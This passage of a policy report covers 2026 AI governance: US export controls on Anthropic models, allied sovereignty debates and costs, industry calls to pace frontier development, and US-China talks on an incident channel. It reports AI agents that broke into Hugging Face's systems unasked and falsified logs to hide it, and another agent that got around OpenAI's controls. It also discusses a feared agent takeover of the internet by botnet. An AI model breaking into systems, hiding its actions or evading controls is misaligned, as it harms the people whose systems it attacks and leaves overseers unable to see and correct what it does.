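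The letter to Anthropic was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, because giving them controlled technology counts as a "deemed export", even if both people are in the same office in San Francisco.

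Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The law firm sees several difficulties.

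First, it is unclear whether an AI model counts as "technology" under export law. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter does not name any such item. Biden's 2025 rule on AI exports covered a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, but not the model as such.

Second, Anthropic's customers never receive the model. It runs on servers that Anthropic controls, and customers exchange text with it over the internet. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under the controls, which suggests that some members thought the bureau lacked this power.

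Third, the rule on military intelligence names particular countries, while the letter required a licence for every foreigner. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it finds no precedent for using that worry to restrict a customer in Canada or France.

A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Because Commerce has withdrawn the requirement, a court may never settle these questions, and the department could impose it again. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to stop a dangerous model, but it wanted Congress to define that power in law, with a transparent process and technical evidence.

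In June the United States took only hours to stop a leading company from serving its customers, but export law only let the government control who used the model. It would need different powers to keep an international promise to limit training or what Americans do with a model at home.

### What allies said and what they did

The strongest reactions came in speeches. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called it a bad idea ever to have only one option. At the G7 summit in Évian, Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight. Narendra Modi, a guest at the summit, asked for "broad and inclusive" access. Some European politicians began to talk about an American "kill switch".

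Other countries had already worried that the United States might cut them off. Mathilde Velliet of the French Institute of International Relations told Bloomberg, in a report republished by The Edge Singapore, that the order made real a risk "that had been on everyone's mind". More than 170 technology executives protested the order because it took good tools away from people who defend computer networks.

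Governments did much less than they said. The G7 discussed a scheme to give trusted partners access to the best American models, but had not set one up by October. In late June, within weeks of Macron's warning, the EU joined Pax Silica, the US-led group on AI supply chains. The EU's chief digital official, Roberto Viola, went to Washington to sign. His main request was a guarantee of access to American chips and models, but he did not get even an informal one, according to *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners 2026).

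The largest European plan predated the order. The European Commission proposed its Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June (European Commission, *Study on Cloud and AI Development in the EU*, 2026), nine days before Commerce wrote to Anthropic. The act would set sovereignty requirements for cloud services that public bodies buy, and the Commission proposed it alongside a law on chips. Both still need the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. ICLE, a research centre on law and economics, gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for adopting the Cloud and AI Development Act.

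Canada had also been ready to spend billions on domestic data centres and AI services before the order, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). By October it was discussing a closer partnership with the EU, partly to strengthen the bargaining power of both. In its first four months, the order appears to have changed arguments more than budgets. Governments could use it to defend plans they already had, and opponents of those plans found it harder to dismiss the risk.

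### Why dependence leads middle powers to build

The fear of losing access is the most obvious reason for states to build their own AI. Reiners thinks Europeans exaggerate the risk. He sees the order as a hasty response to a reported jailbreak, using the only tool the administration had, and points out that Washington could pressure its allies without harming some of its most valuable companies. He is probably right about the motive. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) explains that the US companies would suffer too, because their valuations depend on customers around the world.

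But customers can lose a service even if the supplier's government has no quarrel with them. Britain lost access and could not get an exemption, although the order was not aimed at it. A middle power that trusts the United States completely would still have to plan for sudden US decisions about security.

Restricting access to models also takes effect faster than restricting chip sales. A country that has bought chips can keep using them after the seller's government bans further sales, but it can lose access to a model on an American server in minutes. Mint's *AI in the grip of state control?* argues that the contest is moving from chips to control over who may use AI itself.

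Price is a weaker reason to build a frontier model. Anthropic charges a fifth less for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. As long as several companies compete, a country can usually buy AI more cheaply than it can develop it. Price would become a stronger reason if only one or two suppliers remained, or if governments decided who could buy from them.

Security uses create a more serious problem. If a new model can find flaws in the software that runs banks and power stations, organisations that have the model can repair those flaws first, while the others stay exposed to anyone who steals the model or builds a similar one. Allies faced a small delay of this kind when Commerce restored Mythos 5 to American operators of critical infrastructure before foreign ones. According to the consultancy Dragoman, the closest US intelligence partners had spent months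 arranging access to Mythos for their agencies and banks.

Finally, a country with nothing to offer has little influence over the terms. The economist Clemens Fuest estimates that Europe controls less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure. Viola's failure in Washington fits this, though the EU also had less reason to expect a guarantee after agreeing to join Pax Silica without one.

### Five ways to depend less

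| Option | What it protects | What others could still withhold | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build frontier models | Access to a leading model | Chips to train the next one | Very high cost, with no certainty of catching up |
| Use open-weight models | Any model already downloaded | Later versions and new chips | They may be weaker than the best closed models |
| Pool computing power | A place to run models | New chips and spare parts | Members must agree who pays and who has priority |
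| Negotiate access | Continued use of the best models | Everything, if the supplier breaks its promise | Washington has so far refused a guarantee |
| Use supply chains as leverage | Access, by making a cut-off costly | Access, if the threat fails | Carrying out the threat harms a country's own exporters |

Open-weight models are the quickest option. Once a bank has downloaded one, no government can switch it off. Many of the best are Chinese, and they cost much less to run than American models. Dragoman notes that four of the five most popular models on OpenRouter, a site that offers hundreds, were already Chinese in early June. Reiners considers the Chinese models' performance comparable with that of American models, while Dragoman puts the best American models eight to ten months ahead.

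Both views may be reasonable for different tasks. A nine-month-old model can summarise documents well, but a defender using it to look for flaws would often find them later than an attacker with a newer model. A cheap open-weight model is therefore a good fallback for most work but a poor replacement for Mythos 5. Its developer could also stop publishing new versions, so a country that relies on Chinese releases would still be partly dependent on a foreign developer.

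Pooled computing power would give middle powers somewhere to run these models. The EU wants to at least triple its 12 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2035, according to the Belfer Center. Washington could stop new deliveries of American chips, but the machines already in Europe would keep running, which would give the members time to find an alternative.

Negotiated access would be the cheapest option if the United States kept its word. The letter of 26 June shows that the United States can exempt named organisations and their foreign staff, so it could exempt allied banks and security agencies in advance. It could also promise notice before withdrawing access. But a government would most want to break that promise in an emergency, and the order took effect on the day it arrived.

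Supply chains could make it more damaging for the United States to break a commitment to its allies, since American chip designers depend on ASML's machines and South Korean memory. France dropped its objections to Pax Silica after informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy American export controls, such as those on ASML's machines, so Europe kept control of its best bargaining tool. But withholding the machines would hurt ASML and invite retaliation, and the machines contain American parts. The threat may be more useful for getting Washington to negotiate than as something Europe would ever carry out.

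### What sovereignty would cost

The Commission estimates that Europe needs to invest €320 billion over ten years to strengthen its autonomy in cloud services, AI and chips, Agence Europe reports. CERRE's *Can the EU reconcile digital sovereignty and economic competitiveness?* (2025) cites a similar figure, €300 billion, from supporters of a complete set of European alternatives. The EU's proposed competitiveness fund would provide about €55 billion for digital leadership. Private investors and national governments would have to provide the rest, or the EU would have to choose a few priorities.

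The more public argument is about the cost of the Cloud and AI Development Act's rules. The Commission's upper estimate is €18 billion over ten years. ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims* reported that a study by the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a think tank, put the cost at €115 billion. CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, paid for the study. It had condemned the act in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026), published the day the Commission proposed it. The Commission also has an interest, since a low estimate makes its proposal easier to pass.

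The figures differ mainly because ECIPE counts more things. Its total for 2027 to 2036 consists of:

- €79.1 billion for moving applications to other providers, rewriting code and redesigning systems
- €34 billion for higher cloud prices
- €1.9 billion for benefits that arrive late because organisations postpone digital projects

Most of the total depends on how widely the EU applies its strictest rules. ECIPE assumes 20% of the affected computing work would fall under the two highest levels of protection. It also assumes the rules would reach 25% of the cloud services private companies use in critical industries, such as banking, energy and health. The act lets the Commission extend requirements to such companies, but nobody knows how often it would. The estimate ranges from €35.6 billion with narrow application to €233 billion with broad application, according to the Greek technology site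 InfoCom (2026). Even the lowest figure is about twice the Commission's upper estimate.

The study does not put a monetary value on security, resilience or independence, so it cannot show whether the act is worth its cost. Agence Europe reports that the Commission expects public authorities to save between €21 billion and €61 billion over ten years, much of it by buying services together. ECIPE puts the direct cost to public budgets at €33.3 billion. If both were right, the public sector could end up between €12 billion worse off and €28 billion better off. This range is only a rough guide because the two estimates use different methods.

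Critics of the study reply that dependence costs money too. According to Cybernews' *US tech lobbies warn Europe*, Europeans already pay American cloud companies well over €11.5 billion a year, which is one tenth of ECIPE's ten-year total. This comparison proves little, because customers would also have to pay a European company for the same services. The relevant cost of dependence is the damage from an interruption, multiplied by its likelihood, plus whatever a supplier with few competitors can overcharge.

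None of these sums is an estimate of what it would cost to build a European rival to Fable 5. A government could pay all the costs of the act and still use American or Chinese models on servers that only Europeans control.

### European models or American partners?

Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, wants Europe to have its own models. He has a commercial interest in this, but that does not make the argument wrong. A European developer would answer to European courts, and European governments could direct it in an emergency as Washington directed Anthropic. CER's *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* (2026) describes a similar justification for the act's restrictions, that nothing else would sufficiently reduce the risks of a kill switch and foreign spying.

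But protection could leave Europe with worse technology. RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty* warns that companies sheltered from global competition may become uncompetitive. Even European suppliers do not all support the act. *EU's Cloud and AI Development Act will increase dependency on US tech* (Lauwereys, 2026) reports that their association, CISPE, says the act would increase dependence on American technology because most independent providers could not meet its conditions. CISPE's members would lose contracts under such rules, but their complaint also suggests that few services in Europe are free of foreign technology.

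Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy for middle powers, favours integration with American laboratories. ICLE argues that Europe should gain influence inside the Western system because frontier computing power is available only there. Integration gives a country the best models soon after release and avoids the cost of duplicating them. Washington would also lose more by cutting Europe off if enough American revenue, data centres and staff were there.

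Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for a European technology industry under the name EuroStack, opposes this strategy. Integration can increase the damage from a cut-off faster than it reduces the likelihood of one, because each hospital or ministry that adopts an American service makes leaving more expensive. The June order supports her on one important point, since Britain received no exemption even though it was already closely integrated, with years of joint model testing.

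A country doesn't have to use either strategy for everything. It loses little if a marketing department goes without Fable 5 for 18 days, and building a national model to prevent that would waste money. Hospitals, payment systems and armed forces need a tested replacement that works immediately, but an older open-weight model on domestic servers may be enough. Only a few uses, such as finding software flaws before attackers do, need a model close to the frontier at all times. For those, a firm agreement with an American company and the US government is probably the realistic choice for years, because no middle power has a comparable model.

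### Building together: collaboration or rivalry?

The EU's shared data centres and a possible partnership with Canada would count as collaboration. A joint model would reach level 7 (joint development) on the seven-level scale, but neither it nor the data centres would require anyone to limit their own AI development. ECIPE's study suggests that the benefits would be uneven. Providers that could meet the strictest requirements are mostly in France and Germany, so smaller member states might have to pay more to buy from abroad.

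Partners who build AI together become competitors when they try to match the leading American and Chinese models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, adding a competitor usually increases the danger. A coalition that only wanted reliable access would not need to race. It could run existing models, keep enough computing power for emergencies, and train specialists to test what others build.

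Sovereignty also conflicts with safety, because someone may have to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening and improve its safeguards before bringing it back. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. Middle powers could avoid part of the problem by running a shared closed model in several member countries, under a rule that a majority of member governments could shut it down but no single one could. They would have to trust one another with that power, which may be easier than trusting the United States with it.

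## July to October 2026: AI companies and scientists ask for a coordinated slowdown

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Nobody had asked them to. Anthropic and other laboratories had similar but less serious incidents. Before the attack, the evidence that people could lose control of AI had come mostly from theory and experiments.

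Many Americans were already angry about AI for other reasons, especially the spread of data centres. The writer Jasmine Sun argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that this anger merged with fear of uncontrolled agents. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that the leading companies were racing to build something that could destroy humanity. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* points out that others had resigned with similar warnings since 2023 and attracted far less attention.

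### A letter from inside the companies

Employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatures that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a count by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The commentator Zvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the number later reached 1,224 and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

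Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to create the technical methods and institutions "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. The signatories wanted the means to slow down in case they were needed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause.

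The 2023 pause letter left no way to check that every company had stopped, and the employees' letter starts from that problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem, that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. But the employees' letter required very little of the companies, since a company can endorse research on slowing down while going as fast as before.

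In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues found evidence for the letter's premise that companies are moving rapidly towards fully automated AI research, but considered other parts of the letter's case less clear.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Dario Amodei, who in 2024 had wanted democracies to scale up quickly, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack suggested what a more capable group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

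Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling later ones. He now believes an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. Under his plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

| Step | What would happen | Who has to agree |
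|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside specialists, such as METR's, work inside a company with access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety promises and report incidents. | The company alone |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies set common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress. | The other companies, and governments where the law stands in the way |
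| Global coordination | Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian states, as far as they can verify them. | Governments, above all those of the United States and China |

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately and asked governments to require them at other companies. It could not take the other steps alone. Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express. He envisaged four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause.

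One of these levels is a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and Amodei cites the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks as a model for it. The New Indian Express article objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether its AI is training a successor or answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but China would have to admit them too.

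The evaluators would also need a way to measure the speed of progress. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI later suggested tracking its base models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Companies improve their models a great deal after the first stage of training, which produces the base model, so this measure alone would miss some of the progress that a limit was meant to slow.

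### How much time a lead could buy

Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he warns that if China took the lead, it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore wants tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment. He also wants measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a better model's answers (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

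Finke and Dragoman give estimates that put the American lead at seven to ten months, less than the year or two of extra safety work that Amodei hopes for. To get that much time, the United States would have to widen its lead or persuade China to slow down as well, and trying to widen the lead may make China harder to persuade.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what China would do if it saw an overwhelming American lead coming. He cites a warning that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the advantage became permanent. This resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage a project that is about to win.

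The New Indian Express article cites a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to catch up. That danger ends when the country behind comes to believe that a catastrophe would do it more harm. Cutting its chip supply does not end the danger. By the newspaper's count, Amodei spent three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

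### What other companies and Beijing replied

Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, also expressed support.

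Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and noted that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns. He has also called for all laboratories to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve customers rather than to make AI improve itself. This would slow the process Amodei fears most, but outsiders would need to see how each company divided its computing power.

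Alberto reports that China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Beijing had objected to chip controls on similar grounds in Geneva in 2024. Amodei's essay was unlikely to change Beijing's mind, because it came from an American executive and asked for tighter controls as well as restraint.

### The Security Council hears the companies

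France invited Altman and Amodei to brief the UN Security Council on 23 September. Amodei made four requests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026):

- agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons;
- common standards for testing models;
- better methods of evaluation and verification;
- international reporting of serious safety incidents.

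A reporting system would be at level 4 on the seven-level scale. A binding ban would be at level 5, or level 6 if it included inspections. The list does not include a limit on the speed of AI development, but Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each model it released safe.

Altman made fewer specific requests. He told the Council that people "could lose control of the future to AI" and that the industry must not accept too much risk just because the benefits seemed too great to delay (Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026*, 2026). He wanted accountable governments to shape the most important decisions and said this would require international cooperation (The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

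In the same meeting, Yoshua Bengio told governments not to accept the companies' claim that they were trapped in a race, because the race was "the product of choices" that the companies themselves had made (Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*). Clément Delangue of Hugging Face worried that safeguards meant to stop attackers could also hinder defenders. His company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American models had more restrictions.

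China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. Michael Kratsios said again that the United States opposes a global regulator, and proposed that governments develop their own expertise and share good practice. The briefing was level 1 (talks).

Late in September, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton also appealed to governments in a paper with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. The names matter because they include senior people at two competing companies and two of the industry's best-known critics.

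### Washington offers an accord but no slowdown

Within three days of Amodei's essay, Donald Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" and argued that whoever won AI would win overall. The day before the Council met, he told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and that it led China by a lot and would keep its lead. He then discussed AI with Xi Jinping in Washington, where the two governments agreed on an incident channel.

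On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the US government's term for AI in general. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

According to Zvi in *AI #188*, the accord also asked for embedded evaluators and allowed the companies to meet and agree on safety standards. Washington therefore accepted the first of Amodei's steps and part of the second, but refused the slowdown those steps were meant to support. The permission to meet may prove the most useful part, but it does not change competition law, so companies that agreed to delay their models could still be sued. The accord falls outside the seven-level scale because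 it is an arrangement between one government and its own companies.

### Did the companies mean it?

Sceptics suspect that the companies asked for a slowdown because they knew it would not happen. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's initial public offering. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that Anthropic went ahead with the offering in November, around the time it released Fable 5.2. A company about to sell shares has a reason to seem powerful and responsible.

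The companies did make some costly decisions. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until the end of the month. It paused more work in September after another agent got around its controls, and it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its instructions. Anthropic suspended its riskier training for several weeks, and Meta delayed Muse for months.

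These decisions show that companies will hold back a model they consider unsafe, at least for a while. They are weaker evidence that a company would slow down for the sake of the whole industry, because each company was dealing with problems in its own systems that could also have brought lawsuits or lost it customers. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within two months of cancelling its predecessor.

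Continued spending doesn't prove that the warnings were insincere, either. Like the states in the two-state example, a company that believes in the danger may still race if it expects its rivals to. Bengio's objection is strongest here, because a few companies make most of the leading models and, if the law allowed it, they could agree on a limit far more easily than two hostile governments could. A company that wanted to prove it was sincere could publish the exact limit it would accept if named competitors accepted it too.

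The promise to admit outsiders is the easiest to check. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and by early December OpenAI had allowed them in some form. Karpf doubts they will achieve much. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank obeys its supervisors because the government can punish it, and METR has no such power.

Amodei (2026) addressed part of this objection on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asked for laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace development at the frontier. Such laws would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors. Asking for them is better evidence of sincerity than the first essay, although it requires less of Anthropic than complying with them would.

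The other charge, that a slowdown would protect the companies' lead, is correct about the plan's design. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Anthropic has also argued that China is most likely to cooperate on safety if the United States keeps its advantage in computing power. Safety rules can also hurt smaller companies that cannot afford to comply. A plan that protects the leader can still make everyone safer if a long lead allows the leader to be careful, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But China has to accept the plan too, and it could object much as the Soviet Union did to the Baruch Plan.

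Alexandr Wang, who helped devise Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and now runs Meta's AI work, added his own warning on 22 November. The day before, a mathematician at Anthropic had claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with Claude's help. Other mathematicians were still checking the proof. Wang thought the remaining obstacles to AI surpassing people in every field were practical know-how and experimentation rather than intelligence (Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*). He expected AI to automate its own research soon, and warned that it would be very hard to control if nobody limited how far it improved itself.

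Wang called it lazy thinking to treat this outcome as inevitable. When he described what leaders could do, he cited Meta's delay of Muse, its part in the White House accord and Zuckerberg's proposal on computing power (ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026)). A delay by one company and a voluntary accord are small measures compared with the danger he described.

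In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that making the risk very small would probably require a deal with China, because it would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead allows. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first.

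## May to December 2026: the United States and China begin talks on AI risk

The kind of deal Lifland wants would have to come out of talks that the United States and China had only just resumed. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and discussed AI each time. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue about its risks and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

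### Mythos and the return to talks

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that it would not release the model to the public. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls the announcement the turning point in efforts to restart the official talks, which had stopped after one meeting in Geneva in 2024.

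China had a particular reason to worry, because no Chinese organisation belonged to Project Glasswing and Dario Amodei turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access to Mythos. The American government worried more about criminals or terrorists getting hold of such a model. During the Beijing summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads trade negotiations with China, said the two countries would discuss guardrails and mentioned Mythos, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

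Mythos was probably not the only reason for the talks. AI Safety in China reports that a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had called for official talks in January, before Anthropic's announcement. But the model gave both sides a recent example to point to. CICIR, an influential Chinese foreign policy institute, cited it in an essay on the day Trump's visit began.

Bessent wanted the talks to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Both governments could support that aim, but China would have to give up more, because Chinese companies publish nearly all their models and criminals can download them too. MacCarthy and Schonander expect China to see any pressure on open-weight models as an attempt to hold its companies back.

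### Beijing announces a dialogue and Washington stays silent

On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the leaders had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House made no matching announcement. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit opens with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", and its title presents the results as deals for American workers, farmers and industry. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* interprets the silence as an early sign that the two governments were not equally ready for the talks.

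Trump's doubts may also explain it. He told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but found it hard to propose them while the two countries were competing.

Bessent expected the dialogue to start within four to eight weeks, but it took four months. On 3 September Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official conversation (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Xiao held Beijing partly responsible because it had not published an agenda, which left Americans to propose most of the subjects.

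Officials finally discussed AI at trade consultations in New York the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the Americans proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security.

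### Comparing the Washington texts

Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* describes the summit as short on breakthroughs, but the two governments published nearly identical passages on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages, and the Chinese one also appears in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

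| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Their status | The two countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |
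| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | Beijing "respects the US side's wording" |

Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes a polite reply from the Chinese foreign ministry that does not adopt it. The American name leaves the channel's scope very wide, since an "SI incident" could be anything from a faulty chatbot to a cyberattack by hundreds of agents.

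Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests that the governments counted the September consultations as the first. Neither text defines an incident, names the officials who would staff the channel or obliges either government to use it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. On 17 November, two days before the leaders met again, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

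The two governments also wanted different things from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". Guo described it as a pathway to AI that benefits everyone and wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing the technology, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The two governments could still warn each other about accidents, but they would probably disagree about any proposal to turn the talks into wider rules.

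### The meeting in Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, but warned that they should have no illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

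Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted the two countries to communicate and coordinate better on AI safety, so that AI always stays under human control. The two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for their countries' overall relationship. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts Xi's call for cooperation with Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. But Trump also told the summit that AI had "some bad elements" and that people had to watch it.

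The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, an agreement Xinhua had not reported. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the promise. One is that humans are involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other is that no "major military operation" begins without a human. The first would apply to a ship's automatic defence against an incoming missile, but the second probably would not.

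No written statement released after the talks contains the agreement, according to the US government broadcaster VOA. Bessent may still have reported it accurately, since governments often leave things out of their accounts of such meetings, and China had already accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons in Lima in 2024. But both governments reported the Lima understanding. The Shenzhen promise covers more weapons but is weaker, because China could deny having made it.

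Even a written version would, like the Lima statement, leave open how much control a human must have. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He fears that without clear limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on AI recommendations. He wants governments to work out concrete scenarios in which an AI error could start or prolong a war.

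It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the leaders did discuss AI, but neither Xinhua's account nor the report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session, a delegation or a date for the next round. The governments could count the leaders' conversation as the exchange, but specialists would need a separate meeting to compare testing methods. Neither account mentions the incident channel.

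### What an incident channel needs

The governments would first have to find out about incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need laws requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, because companies run the models. Even an honest company might report late if its agents hid an incident from it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July falsified logs to conceal what they were doing.

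The two sides would then need a threshold for reporting incidents to each other. Triolo suggests reporting when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would give an earlier warning but might produce so many alerts that officials stopped reading them. By the time an incident met Chan's threshold, the hospital would already know something was wrong, but not who had caused it.

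The governments could set one threshold for informing technical staff and another for leaders. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. News of a minor intrusion would not need to reach them. The governments must also decide which kinds of event count as incidents. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether an incident would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash.

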